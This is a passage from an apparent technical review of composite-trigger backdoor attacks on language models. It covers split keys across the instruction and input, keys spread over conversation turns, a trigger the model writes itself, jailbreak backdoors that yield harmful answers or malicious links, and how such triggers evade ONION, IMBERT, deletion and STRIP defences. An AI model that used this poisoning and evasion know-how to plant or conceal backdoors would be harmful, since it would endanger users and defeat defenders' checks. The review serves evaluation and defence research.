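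The trigger in *AutoBackdoor*, by a different team, is still a fixed phrase. Li and colleagues require every poisoned instruction to contain the agent's chosen phrase, such as "fast food", word for word, and only the surrounding text varies. After training on 1,000 clean and 200 poisoned examples, three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters recommended McDonald's in 94–96% of tests. GPT-4o did so in 99.85% of tests after the team uploaded 200 poisoned examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. These results are not evidence that a trigger can work without fixed words.

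### Subtracting the clean model's errors

A high ASR can also arise because the altered text misleads a model that has no backdoor. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, propose running the same altered texts through a clean model and taking the difference:

ASRD = | ASR(f_p, T_p) − ASR(f_c, T_p) |

Here f_p is the poisoned model, f_c is a clean model of the same type, and T_p is the set of test texts with the trigger. Shen and colleagues applied this to triggers that rewrite a text in a particular style or sentence structure, and to an ordinary inserted trigger. The table shows some results for BERT.

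| Trigger | Dataset | ASR, clean model | ASR, backdoored model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biblical style | Film reviews | 79.98% | 94.70% | 14.72 |
| Song-lyric style | Hate speech | 90.75% | 90.93% | 0.18 |
| Sentence structure | Film reviews | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 |
| Sentence structure | News | 6.02% | 94.09% | 88.07 |
| Inserted trigger | Film reviews | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 |

In the hate speech test, the backdoor caused almost no additional errors. Shen and colleagues found two reasons for the clean models' errors. Some rewritten texts were unlike anything in the training data, including about 21% of the film reviews rewritten as poetry. In others, the rewriting had changed the meaning, so the attacker's label was now correct.

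The difference correctly measures the harm the backdoor adds, but it can understate how well the model has learned the trigger. The clean model already misclassified 79.98% of the biblical reviews, so the backdoor could change the result for at most the other 20.02%. If it corrected none of the original errors, it changed 14.72%, or roughly three quarters of the reviews the clean model had classified correctly. To judge whether a model can learn a trigger, researchers should start with texts that a clean model still classifies correctly after the alteration.

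*Poison Attacks against Text Datasets with Conditional Adversarially Regularized Autoencoder* (2020) needs the same check. An autoencoder compresses a text into a list of numbers and then writes a new text from them, which can differ from the original in many words. Adding a sentence normally changes less, but adding "It was a joke" after an insult could still change how a person would judge the comment.

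Shen and colleagues did not test generated sentences, and most studies that did lack the baseline. Li and colleagues give no error rate for a clean detector on their altered comments, but their control with human-written sentences is a rough substitute. If generated sentences mislead a clean model no more than the human-written ones misled the control model, the backdoor accounts for at least 61 of the 99 percentage points. However, according to one passage in their paper, the trigger replaces the second half of the comment. This would remove any insult in that half, so "harmless" might then be the correct label.

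When borrowed sentences were added, NURA's model still classified 82–91% of texts correctly, so extra generated text does not usually cause errors by itself. This is only a partial baseline, because the generator learns from the classifier's loss, which can reward it for writing a truly positive sentence after a negative review. The penalty on the generator's word probabilities limits this but does not rule it out. Running the matching sentences through a clean BERT would show whether they change its predictions without a backdoor.

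Pathmanathan and colleagues partly account for ordinary variation. They count an attack as successful only if the answer's safety score drops by more than one standard deviation above the average drop for a clean model. If a clean model's drops follow a normal distribution, about 16% of its answers would also count as successful attacks. Only about 13 percentage points of the 29% attack success rate at the lowest poisoning rate would then come from the backdoor.

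The need for a baseline is clearest in *AutoBackdoor*, where the test counts how often the model names McDonald's in reply to requests about fast food. An unaltered model would often do that too.

### What if users paste machine-written text?

When the trigger is a generator's style, a user can accidentally supply the complete trigger by asking the same generator to finish a comment and posting the result, since the attacker creates the trigger the same way. Text from a different generator is more like a partial trigger, and its effect depends on whether the model has learned to recognize one generator's style or machine-written text in general.

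This makes accidental activation hard for an attacker to control. Suppose 5% of messages end with a machine-written passage and the backdoor activates on one in five of those passages. That gives 10,000 accidental activations per million messages, as many as a trigger word would cause if it appeared in 1% of messages. An attacker could reduce accidental activations of a word trigger by choosing a rarer word, but can't control how many people use chatbots to write.

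None of the studies discussed here measured how often ordinary machine-written text sets off such a backdoor, since Zhang and Pei's test on 5,000 general queries was for word triggers. The nearest evidence comes from sentences written by the attacker's own generator. In NURA, borrowed sentences flipped most labels until the researchers added cross-trigger examples. Pathmanathan and colleagues also had their generator write harmless rewrites, which kept their correct preference labels. The chatbot learned to tell these from the harmful ones only when the training data contained enough of them.

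Both results suggest that a model at first responds to the generator's text in general, but they don't show whether it would also respond to another generator's text. Li and colleagues assume that classifiers can tell LSTM text from GPT-2 text. If they can, a backdoor trained on one might not respond to the other. Text from NURA's generator should be even more distinctive, because training changes how the generator writes and only the attacker has a copy.

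An attacker could also add correctly labeled sentences from popular chatbots to the training data. The limit on ASR minus FTR would then depend on how much the attacker's generator differs from those chatbots, and this difference may be smaller than the one between the generator and human writers.

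## What changes when the keys are spread over a prompt or a conversation?

When the keys are spread out, the trigger depends on where each key appears as well as on which keys are present. A prompt that contains every key but has one in the wrong place is only a partial trigger, so the attacker has more kinds of partial trigger to train against.

### One word in the instruction, one in the input

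Huang and colleagues call their method the Composite Backdoor Attack. Their most detailed results come from the Emotion dataset, which has 16,000 short training messages, each expressing one of six emotions. The instruction is always "Detect the sentiment of the sentence", and the input is a message. As before, the key for the instruction is "instantly", the key for the message is "frankly", and the label the attacker wants is "joy".

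Training minimises the sum of three average losses:

w\* = argmin over w of { E_clean[ L(M(w, p), s) ] + E_complete[ L(M(w, p₊), s₊) ] + E_partial[ L(M(w, p₋), s) ] }

Here w is the model's weights, M(w, p) is its answer to a clean prompt p, and s is the correct answer. The prompt p₊ contains the complete trigger and is paired with the attacker's answer s₊, while p₋ contains a partial trigger and is paired with the correct answer. L measures how far the model's answer is from the one in the training set. As written, the formula gives the three groups equal weight however many examples they contain, but in practice the researchers adjust the balance by changing the number of partial-trigger examples.

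Splitting the keys between the instruction and the message makes each part look less odd. With one key in each, perplexity rose by about 505 for the instruction and 572 for the message. The instruction's perplexity rose by about 1,601 when it held both keys, and the message's rose by about 1,294 when it did. Splitting helps the attacker only if the defender checks the parts separately. For the whole prompt, the split trigger raised perplexity by about 27, compared with 31 for two keys in the instruction and 22 for two in the message.

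### Both keys in the wrong places

Huang and colleagues first trained LLaMA-7B on complete triggers alone, then added examples with one key missing, and finally added examples with misplaced keys. The table shows how often each model wrongly answered "joy" at a poisoning rate of 10%. The attack success rate (ASR) was above 99.9% for all three backdoored models.

| Keys in the prompt | Complete triggers only | Missing-key examples added | Misplaced-key examples also added | Clean model |
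|---|---|---|---|---|
| "instantly" in the instruction | 1.86% | 2.37% | 1.42% | 2.29% |
| "frankly" in the message | 99.96% | 2.61% | 1.66% | 2.41% |
| Both in the instruction | 95.22% | 44.25% | 1.42% | 2.97% |
| Both in the message | 100.00% | 22.62% | 1.74% | 2.81% |
| Both, in swapped places | 93.95% | 3.01% | 1.23% | 2.49% |
| "frankly" in the instruction | 93.83% | 3.04% | 1.42% | 2.33% |
| "instantly" in the message | 2.06% | 2.33% | 1.15% | 2.17% |

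The first model had learned a one-word rule, like the invented classifier with weights of 12 and 0. It responded to "frankly" in either part of the prompt and ignored "instantly".

Adding examples with a missing key stopped the model from responding to single keys. But it still often responded when both keys were in the same part, although it had never seen that arrangement in training. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model is not very sensitive to the keys' position.

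The result for swapped keys shows that the model only partly ignored position. If it had ignored position entirely, it would have reacted to swapped keys as strongly as to the complete trigger, but it reacted to them only 3% of the time. Swapping the keys puts both in the wrong place, whereas one is still in its proper place when both are in the same part. The model had apparently learned to give a misplaced key less weight, but one correctly placed key could still make up for it.

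The researchers then added three kinds of examples with misplaced keys: both in the instruction, both in the message, and the two swapped. This brought every false triggered rate (FTR) below the clean model's, so no accidental activation is visible at this poisoning rate.

The paper lists and tests seven kinds of partial trigger, but its appendix says that the last two in the table needed no training examples. If training used the other five, the examples with complete and partial triggers would together equal 60% of the original dataset's size, rather than the 80% needed for all seven.

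The number of near misses grows faster with the number of keys when position matters. With n keys and n parts, each key can be absent or in any of the n parts, which gives (n + 1)^n arrangements. Excluding the one with no keys and the one that is the complete trigger leaves (n + 1)^n − 2 near misses, or seven for two keys and 62 for three. If only the presence of the keys counts, there are two and six. Huang and colleagues mainly test two parts and acknowledge that dividing a prompt into many more would make false activations hard to prevent.

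### Fewer poisoned examples

At a poisoning rate of 3%, or 480 complete-trigger examples, LLaMA-7B reached an ASR of 100%, and its FTR was at most 2.06% for any of the seven kinds of partial trigger. The clean model had an ASR of 16.5%, probably because the test also counts messages that already express joy.

The attack was much less reliable at 1%, or 160 examples. LLaMA-7B reached an ASR of only 28.1%, not far above the clean model. GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, reached 81.5%, but "instantly" in the instruction alone activated the backdoor 32.94% of the time. At 3%, GPT-J's ASR rose to 96.17% and the FTR for "instantly" alone fell to 3.44%.

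Cutting only the partial-trigger examples did similar damage. At 3% poisoning, halving their number raised the same FTR for GPT-J from 3.44% to 35.11%.

A composite trigger also needs more poisoned data than a single word. Huang and colleagues compared it on five models with a single key in the instruction and a single key in the message. With 1% of the data poisoned, the single key had the higher attack success rate in nine of the ten comparisons. With 10% poisoned, every version had a success rate close to 100%.

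The attack also worked on two other text datasets. In one, the model classified tweets as hateful or normal. In the other, it followed general instructions, and the backdoor made it add a malicious link to its answer. At 10% poisoning, both had an ASR of almost 100% and an FTR close to zero. Triggers with up to two keys in each part also reached an ASR of nearly 100% on Emotion, but the researchers don't report their FTR, so it is unclear whether those models required all the keys.

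### Are larger models harder to attack?

Huang and colleagues say that they are, based on three sizes of LLaMA and the Emotion dataset.

| Share of training set poisoned | ASR, 7 billion parameters | ASR, 13 billion | ASR, 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.5% | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| 1% | 28.1% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| 3% | 100% | 89.9% | 96.5% |
| 5% | 98.3% | 99.97% | 50.3% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 98.2% | 100% |
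| 15% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

They argue that the smallest model needed 3% poisoning for stable results, the middle one at least 5%, and the largest, with 30 billion parameters, at least 10%. But at 1% poisoning, both larger models had a much higher ASR than the smallest, and at 3%, the largest had a higher ASR than the middle one. The claim that the largest model needs 10% depends on a single result, the drop in its ASR to 50.3% at 5% poisoning.

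Smaller models showed similar drops. When poisoning rose from 3% to 5%, GPT-J fell from 96.2% to 84.7%, and BLOOM-7B from 94.5% to 76.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model sometimes learns too much from the partial triggers and starts to treat the keys as a sign to behave normally. This is plausible, since FTR also fell for BLOOM and the largest LLaMA. However, the ratio of partial to complete triggers was the same at 3% and 5%, so it can't explain why the problem appeared only at the higher rate.

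Chance differences between training runs could also have caused the drops. The researchers repeated each evaluation three times, but they don't report training each model more than once. Training several models from different random starting points would show whether 50.3% is typical.

Newer studies don't support a simple rule either. *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (Hao, Yang and Lin, 2024) used pairs of conversation topics as triggers. ASR was higher for a model with 7 billion parameters than for one with 1.1 billion, rising from 76% to 94% with one pair of topics and from 86% to 93% with another. This trend is the opposite of the earlier one, although both triggers have two keys. However, the two models came from different developers and differed in more than size.

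Most other evidence on size comes from simpler triggers or other kinds of poisoning. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found that larger models were more susceptible on average, but that Google's Gemma 2 models probably showed the reverse. *MetaBackdoor*, with input length alone as the trigger, reached an ASR close to 100% on Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed was nearly constant across model sizes, which is also evidence against a strong effect of size.

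*ToxScreen* (2026) tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and found no consistent relationship between size and vulnerability. A backdoor that caused misclassification worked well at most sizes, including 70 billion, but reached only 2–15% success on Llama 3.1 8B. The same model was among the most vulnerable to a backdoor that suppressed refusals. The attacker's aim and the particular model seem to matter at least as much as the number of parameters, so one dip in one LLaMA model is a poor basis for generalising.

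### Keys in separate messages

A chatbot's input normally includes the earlier conversation, so the keys can arrive in different messages. In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024) put one key in each of the user's first two messages and trained the model to refuse the second request, even though it was harmless. Their idea comes from secret sharing in cryptography, which divides a secret into pieces so that anyone with too few of them learns nothing about it.

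They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on about 100,000 conversations. One trigger used the rare strings "bb" and "cf". Another put the names "John" and "Jeff" in front of the messages, as in a transcript copied from a website. They also added conversations with only one key for negative training. The table shows how often the models gave the attacker's chosen refusal.

| Model and keys | Poisoning rate | Both keys | Only the first message's key | Only the second message's key | No keys |
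|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, rare strings | 5% | 99.05% | 3.03% | 0.87% | 0% |
| Mistral, names | 5% | 97.58% | 10.99% | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| Mistral, names | 20% | 85.11% | 9.52% | 1.21% | 0.09% |
| Llama 3, rare strings | 5% | 74.98% | 38.32% | 37.75% | 35.53% |
| Llama 3, rare strings | 20% | 99.74% | 16.70% | 8.23% | 3.85% |
| Llama 3, names | 20% | 89.70% | 42.13% | 9.44% | 6.62% |

Mistral learned the combination fairly well, but Llama 3 had two different problems. With rare strings at 5% poisoning, it refused more than a third of ordinary requests, and adding one key hardly changed that, so it had learned to refuse too often in general. With names at 20% poisoning, it refused only 6.62% of ordinary requests but 42.13% when the first name was present, so the partial trigger caused most of the false activations.

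Differences in design and earlier training are more likely than size to explain why Mistral learned more easily than Llama 3. Tong and colleagues suggest that Mistral's smaller size is the reason, but it has 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 has 8 billion.

They also moved the keys after training Mistral. These are the results at 5% poisoning, including a third trigger made of strings they found with an automated search.

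| Position of the keys | Names | Rare strings | Searched strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 97.58% | 99.05% | 93.94% |
| In reverse order | 98.44% | 69.78% | 93.59% |
| Second key in the third message | 54.37% | 67.88% | 75.58% |
| First key in both messages | 0.17% | 18.87% | 75.58% |

The order of the names doesn't matter, but delaying the second name by one message cut the attack success rate by more than 40 percentage points. Tong and colleagues' claim that the position of the keys doesn't matter is therefore too broad. They attribute the decline to the model forgetting earlier text. A simpler possible explanation is that the complete triggers in training were always in the first two messages.

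The last row of the table shows a partial trigger that training did not cover, one key repeated. Mistral could distinguish "John" followed by "Jeff" from "John" twice. But repeating one of the searched strings activated the backdoor about three quarters of the time, as did repeating one of the rare strings at 20% poisoning. In those cases the model had partly learned to count strange strings instead of checking for two particular ones. Tests with a single key in a single message can't detect this.

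Hao and colleagues used topics instead of words as keys. In one version, the user asks a harmful question about robbery, which the model refuses, and then one about drugs, which it answers. In the other, a harmless conversation about banks comes before a harmful question about robbery. The training set had 2,000 conversations with both topics, along with examples in which the model refused questions on a single harmful topic.

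The backdoored Vicuna-7B gave the harmful answer in 94% of tests with the first pair of topics and 93% with the second. The clean model did so in 12% and 3%. With only one harmful topic, the backdoored model still refused 96% of the time, slightly more often than the clean model.

That is good evidence that one topic was not enough. But Hao and colleagues don't report a separate test with two harmful questions where only one is on a topic from the chosen pair. So in the first version, the model might have learned to answer the second harmful question in a conversation, whatever the topics were.

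### Accidents in longer conversations

Tong and colleagues say that more intricate combinations make users less likely to activate the backdoor by accident. That is true compared with a single key, but a conversation also gives users many chances to write each key.

Suppose one key appears in 2% of messages and the other in 1%, independently. In a conversation with 20 user messages, the chance that both appear somewhere is:

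(1 − 0.98^20) × (1 − 0.99^20) = 0.332 × 0.182 ≈ 6.0%

If both had to appear in the same message, the chance would be 1 − (1 − 0.0002)^20, or about 0.4%. Letting the keys appear anywhere in the conversation therefore makes accidental complete triggers 15 times as common. The real increase would be smaller if the model responds less when the keys are far apart, as Mistral did with the names.

Putting keys in an instruction creates a different problem, because a developer often writes the instruction once and uses it for every input. If the instruction happens to contain "instantly", "frankly" alone would trigger the backdoor for everyone who uses that product. If 1% of messages contained "frankly", the backdoor would go off about 10,000 times per million messages. If the instruction lacked "instantly", the complete trigger would never occur unless users could change the instruction.

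An attacker could choose the victims by putting one of the keys in the instruction. Huang and colleagues suggest using "Siri" or "Alexa" as that key, so that the backdoor works only inside a voice assistant. Someone who tested the same model without that instruction would not find the backdoor, even if they tried every possible user message.

### A trigger word in the model's own answer

The trigger can come from the model's own answer instead of the user's message. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, an attacker first asks a harmless question that is likely to make the model use the word "dormant", such as a question about volcanoes. The attacker then makes a harmful request. If "dormant" appeared in the previous answer, the backdoor makes the model comply. Otherwise, the model should refuse.

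The training examples are matched pairs of conversations with the same first question and the same harmful request. The first answers in a pair are as similar as possible, except that only one contains "dormant". The model complies in that conversation and refuses in the other. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the training set has 50 conversations with the trigger, 50 matched ones without it, and 900 ordinary ones.

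| Model | "dormant" appeared in the first answer | Complied when it appeared (ASR) | Complied when it didn't | Complied after an ordinary first question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.0% | 93.75% | 11.11% | 2% |
| Mistral | 50.5% | 100% | 3.92% | 0% |
| Gemma | 22.0% | 100% | 17.33% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.5% | 83.78% | 0% | 0% |

The ASR counts only conversations in which the word "dormant" appeared. Gemma used the word less than a quarter of the time, so the whole attack would succeed in only about 22% of attempts with these questions. The researchers chose questions that would not always produce the word because they also wanted to test conversations without it. With five hand-picked questions, every model used it in all 200 trials. An attacker who sends both messages can choose such questions, so the high ASR is a reasonable estimate for that attacker.

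The backdoor activated falsely more often than the paper's emphasis on strict control suggests. Gemma complied in about 13 of 75 conversations in which the first question failed to elicit the word "dormant", but in only one of 100 after an ordinary first question. Its answers may have contained near-synonyms such as "inactive", which would fit the earlier finding that "earnestly" could replace "seriously". At higher poisoning rates, Gemma's false activation rate fell to 6–9%.

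The researchers also measured how strongly Llama 2's internal state pointed in a direction associated with refusal, comparing cases where the earlier answer contained "dormant" with cases where it contained another word, such as "serene". "Dormant" lowered this measure in 95 of 100 pairs, from an average of 71.0 to 67.9. Since only one word differed, the word must have caused the change. It is less certain that a change of about 4% is enough to explain the harmful answers, because the researchers did not restore the measure to its former level and check whether the refusals returned.

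The study also does not report what happens when a key is misplaced, as when the user writes "dormant" and the model's answer doesn't contain it. Composite attacks often activated even when a key was in the wrong part of the prompt, until the training data included that case, and this study's matched pairs do not include it. If the word also activates the backdoor when only the user writes it, the trigger is less specific than its design suggests, and a defender could find it by testing user messages alone. The experiments cover only two-turn conversations, so they don't show whether the word still works after several unrelated answers.

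### When one key is easier to learn than the other

One *MetaBackdoor* trigger combines the string "cf" with a minimum input length. The training data covered all four combinations of these two conditions, but the string still dominated until the researchers added harmless examples near the length threshold. They call this feature dominance.

A separate experiment with a length-only trigger helps explain why length is the weaker signal. A language model gives each token a position number, and this model mainly uses the distances between those numbers. The backdoor was meant to activate at 90 tokens. The researchers took inputs of 30 to 60 tokens and multiplied the position numbers, which increased the distances between them. The attacker's label appeared 24.2% of the time with normal numbering, about its natural frequency. This rose to 81.7% when they doubled the numbers and to 100% when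 they tripled them. Adding 40 or 80 to every number, which leaves the distances unchanged, had no effect.

The model had therefore learned a gradual measure of distance, whereas "cf" is either there or not.

Huang and colleagues saw a similar imbalance in models that read both text and images. Their trigger combined the word "perhaps" in the question with a small red square in the picture. The square alone almost never activated the backdoor, but in some tests the word alone did so more than 60% of the time. More poisoned data helped. On one set of questions about pictures, raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 5% cut the word's FTR from 21.88% to 6.00% and raised the ASR from 88.97% to 95.70%. One key can also dominate when both are of the same kind. When the keys were the adverbs "frankly" and "instantly", LLaMA-7B responded only to "frankly" without negative training.

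The number of turns in a conversation can be a more precise condition than length. Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to give a fixed reply only from the ninth turn onward, and only if the user's message contained "cf". ASR was 95.6–98.7%, and the models behaved normally in at least 99.98% of the cases that should not have activated the backdoor. The paper combines these cases into one figure, but even a type of case that made up only 1% of them could have an FTR of at most 2%.

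Chat software marks where each message begins and ends, which gives the model a clearer signal than a gradual increase in length. In a test of the turn condition without "cf", the backdoor worked 97–99% of the time on the ninth turn, whether the conversation had about 1,800 or 3,900 tokens. On the eighth turn, it almost never activated, even in conversations of about 3,800 tokens.

The attacker in this study also has unusual control, because they supply altered training code instead of adding poisoned examples. The code changes the desired answer whenever a conversation meets the condition, and penalises the model for giving any probability to the attacker's reply at other times. For the turn-only trigger in one model, removing this penalty lowered the rate of normal behaviour on earlier turns from 99.99% to 97.44%. Removing the training on normal answers as well lowered it to 5.61%, so the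 model gave the attacker's reply on almost all of those turns.

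## What does checking an input word by word reveal?

A defender can detect a combination trigger by deleting words from the suspicious text, word by word, and watching the model's output. Looking for odd words or trying single words on clean text usually misses the trigger.

### Three tests that sound alike

In a fluency test, the defender checks whether a word looks out of place in its text. In an insertion test, the defender adds the word to clean texts and checks whether the output changes. In a deletion test, the defender removes the word from the suspicious text and again checks the output.

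Researchers sometimes confuse deletion tests with fluency tests. The defence ONION is a fluency test because it measures how much removing words lowers the text's perplexity, and it doesn't use the suspicious model. *SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, 2025) describes it as measuring how the model's predictions change when words are removed, which would make it a deletion test.

The invented classifier with weights of 6 and 6 shows why the difference matters. Suppose its keys are "friends" and "cinema", and it assigns the attacker's positive label to any input that scores above zero.

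| Text | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Clean negative review | −9 | Negative |
| The same review with "friends" added | −3 | Negative |
| The same review with "cinema" added | −3 | Negative |
| Suspicious review with both keys | +3 | Positive |
| Suspicious review after deleting "friends" | −3 | Negative |
| Suspicious review after deleting "cinema" | −3 | Negative |

Both trigger words are common, so a fluency test misses them if they fit the sentence. An insertion test also misses them, because neither word activates the backdoor alone. A deletion test exposes both words, because deleting either one changes the label back.

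Negative training therefore defeats the insertion test only by making every key necessary, so deleting any one key disables the trigger. With the looser weights of 12 and 12, an insertion test would expose either key, but deleting one from the suspicious review would leave a score of +3, and the label would not change.

The deletion test also takes little compute. A 230-word review needs 230 deletions, however many keys the trigger has. Finding the trigger by inserting words from that review into clean text would mean trying up to 26,335 pairs of words if the trigger has two keys, and about two million triples if it has three.

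None of the studies discussed here ran a plain deletion test on a combination trigger, but *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (Sagar, Bhatt and Bidaralli, 2022) ran a similar one. It attacked a toxic comment detector with SOS, the method Yang and colleagues used for their three-word triggers, and then altered 30% of the words in each comment at random, ignoring very common words such as "the".

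If the trigger had three keys and each had a 70% chance of surviving, all three would survive 34% of the time (0.7³), and at least one would survive about 97% of the time. Deleting a letter from each chosen word lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.18% to 34.05%, and using BERT to choose replacement words lowered it to 34.76%. Synonyms lowered it further, to between 22.68% and 26.95%. These results fit a model whose backdoor activates only when all the keys are present. Accuracy on clean comments fell by only one to two percentage points in these tests.

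### When deletion fails

An attacker can defeat a simple deletion test by repeating a trigger word. If the review contains "friends" twice, deleting one copy leaves the trigger complete. The defender can respond by deleting all copies of a word at once. Near-synonyms are harder to handle because some models that learned "seriously" as part of a trigger also responded to "earnestly". A text with both words might still activate the backdoor after either one is deleted.

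Inserting several trigger words can also weaken a fluency test. In *UOR* (2023), ONION did little against such texts. The suggested explanation is that deleting one word leaves perplexity high because the other odd words remain.

Deleting a single word also has little effect on a trigger with many redundant parts. The fixed cinema sentence often worked with only half of its 14 words, so removing one would rarely stop it. If the trigger is a generator's writing style, it may not depend on any particular word either.

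The attacker's choice of output can also make this test unreliable. *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor* (2024) describes a backdoor that makes the model predict labels at random. Deleting any word then changes the output probabilities, so a deletion-based defence called BDDR could not identify the trigger.

Innocent words cause false alarms. In "a sometimes tedious film", removing "tedious" changes the model's prediction because the model was right to rely on that word. In *IMBERT*, He, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured the harm caused by ignoring this problem. Their method approximates a deletion test without running the model again for each word. It calculates how much a small change to each token's embedding would affect the model's confidence in its own prediction, then removes the tokens with the largest effects.

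On short film reviews with rare-word triggers, removing the top three tokens from every text lowered ASR from 100% to 36.7%, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 16.6 percentage points, to 75.8%. A more selective version lowered clean accuracy by only one point but left ASR at 60.4%. A useful deletion test therefore has to identify words that affect the output but shouldn't. For example, "cinema" should not decide whether a review is positive, but a program can't always detect such words as easily as a person can.

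### What the perplexity theorem guarantees

*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) deletes each word in turn and uses GPT-2 to measure how much the text's perplexity falls. If the fall exceeds a threshold, it removes the word before the text reaches the suspect model.

Yang and colleagues analysed this idea for a simple language model that predicts each word only from the one before it. For a text T of m words, they proved that deleting the word w_j gives:

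PPL(T without w_j) ≤ C × [ f(w_j) / p(w_(j−1), w_(j+1)) ]^(1/(m−1)) × PPL(T)^(m/(m−1))

PPL is perplexity, f(w_j) is the deleted word's frequency in the language model's training text, and p is how often its two neighbours appear side by side in that text. C is almost exactly 1. The formula means that deleting a rare word makes a text more predictable if the words on either side of it often appear together.

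The right-hand side is below the original perplexity only if f / p is less than 1 / PPL(T). For a text with a perplexity of 100, the inserted word has to be more than 100 times rarer than the pair it separates. Suppose "great film" makes up one word pair in 10,000, "cf" is one word in 100 million, and "weekend" is one word in 10,000. Putting "cf" between "great" and "film" meets the condition, but putting "weekend" there doesn't, because it is as common as the pair.

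Yang and colleagues conclude that deleting a common word from an arbitrary position will also lower perplexity a lot. This is often true, but the theorem guarantees it only when the word splits a very frequent pair. They also conclude that deleting a word that belongs in the text won't lower perplexity much. An upper limit on perplexity can't establish that, because the actual perplexity may be far below the limit.

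Experiments support the conclusion about misplaced common words. The table shows Qi and colleagues' results for BERT, with ASR before and after ONION.

| Trigger | Film reviews | Offensive posts | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% / 38.05% | 100% / 52.67% | 100% / 52.29% |
| Common words, inserted at random | 93.30% / 38.57% | 98.86% / 23.33% | 100% / 13.29% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% / 75.60% | 100% / 58.67% | 100% / 36.61% |

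Common words did not protect the attacker when they were placed at random. On film reviews and offensive posts, ONION was less effective against the fixed sentence, though it still had some effect.

### How often perplexity exposed the keys

Yang and colleagues tested a variant of ONION without a threshold. They deleted each word in turn and marked the 10% of words whose removal gave the lowest perplexities. They counted a combination trigger as detected if at least one of its keys was marked, and a fixed sentence as detected if more than half of its words were marked.

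| Dataset | Rare word | Fixed sentence | Three-word combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 99.96% | 0.04% | 1.00% |
| Amazon | 99.48% | 0.02% | 0.16% |
| Yelp | 98.28% | 0.01% | 6.68% |
| Twitter | 69.60% | 0.00% | 0.09% |
| Jigsaw | 70.36% | 1.16% | 1.92% |

The rates for rare words are probably lower on Twitter and Jigsaw because those datasets contain insults. Many insults are also rare words, so they can push the trigger out of the top 10%.

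The test detected no fixed trigger sentences on Twitter, largely because of the counting rule. The trigger sentence has ten words, and a detection requires at least six marked words. If the test marks 10% of the text, the text must be at least 60 words long, and few tweets are that long.

The rates for the combination are lower than chance. Marking 10% of the words at random would include at least one of three keys about 27% of the time. The keys were marked less often than that because the test texts contained them inside complete, fluent sentences, where deleting a word usually makes the sentence worse. The results therefore show that words are hard to find inside a fluent sentence, not that three common words are hard to find when they stand alone. Qi and colleagues' results suggest that words standing alone are easier to find.

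In the SOS training data, the keys are at random positions without a sentence around them. A fluency test might therefore find them there even though it misses them when the model is in use, but in this attack the supplier keeps the training data.

ONION had more effect in the experiment by Sagar and colleagues, where it lowered the combination's ASR from 99.18% to 67.76%. But accuracy on clean comments fell from 82.44% to 68.91%, so ONION also removed many words the detector relied on. Replacing words with synonyms at random worked better on both measures.

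### ONION and IMBERT on the composite attack

Huang and colleagues tested ONION on their split trigger, which has one key in the instruction and one in the input. It removed 0% of the instruction keys and 12.10% of the input keys.

However, the attackers chose to make the instruction key the second word of the instruction and to put the input key at the very start of the input, where an adverb such as "frankly" reads naturally. In most of their other experiments, a key could appear anywhere in its part of the prompt, and nobody reports ONION's results for those positions.

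They attribute the low detection rates to the keys hardly changing perplexity. Their measurements contradict this for keys at the end of a sentence, where one key raised the perplexity of each part by over 500 on the Emotion dataset. The favourable positions are a better explanation. The 0% may also be based on very little evidence, because the instruction in the Emotion and Twitter tests is always the same sentence, so the defence catches its key either every time or never.

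ONION would need to remove only one of the two keys to stop the attack. If the model required both, removing 12.10% of the input keys would lower a 100% ASR to about 88%. Huang and colleagues do not report the ASR after ONION.

They do report ASR for IMBERT. On Emotion, with 10% of the data poisoned, it stayed above 95% for the models they tested. But they used the version of IMBERT that ranks words by attention weights, not the one that uses gradients, which measure the effects of small changes to the embeddings. In He and colleagues' tests on BERT, the gradient version located 94.2–98.5% of rare-word triggers, while the attention version located only 35.5–60.6%.

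Huang and colleagues suggest that IMBERT failed because their models learned to predict the next word, which makes the link between input words and the answer less obvious than in a classifier. They may be right, but they used the weaker version of IMBERT, which could also explain the result. Running the gradient version on the same models would help separate the two explanations.

Fluency tests also do poorly when the model itself writes the trigger word. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, the trigger "dormant" appears in the chatbot's previous answer, and ONION barely reduced the attack success rate. This is expected, since the model generated the word to fit its own sentence.

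### Mixing the input with clean text

STRIP examines how stable the prediction is instead of how the text reads. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) applies it to text, images and sound. The defender makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and calculates the entropy of the predictions:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the probability of label i. With two labels, entropy is 1 bit when they are equally likely and about 0.08 bits when one has a probability of 99%. Altering a clean text should make the prediction uncertain. If a trigger survives the alteration, the model should still predict the attacker's label with high probability, so low entropy suggests that the text contains a trigger.

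*RAP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) points out that STRIP's designers expected attackers to insert several trigger words, any one of which would keep the backdoor active. A combination trigger, however, needs all of its words. If each of two words independently has a 50% chance of surviving, at least one survives 75% of the time, but both survive only 25% of the time. STRIP should therefore be worse at catching triggers that require both words.

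Zhang and colleagues tested STRIP on TrojanLM, their attack with generated trigger sentences. They dropped each word of a comment with 50% probability, divided the rest into three to five segments, and inserted these into a clean comment. They set the entropy threshold so that 5% of clean inputs would raise a false alarm. The table shows the share of trigger inputs that STRIP caught, first for generated sentences and then for the same keys inserted at random.

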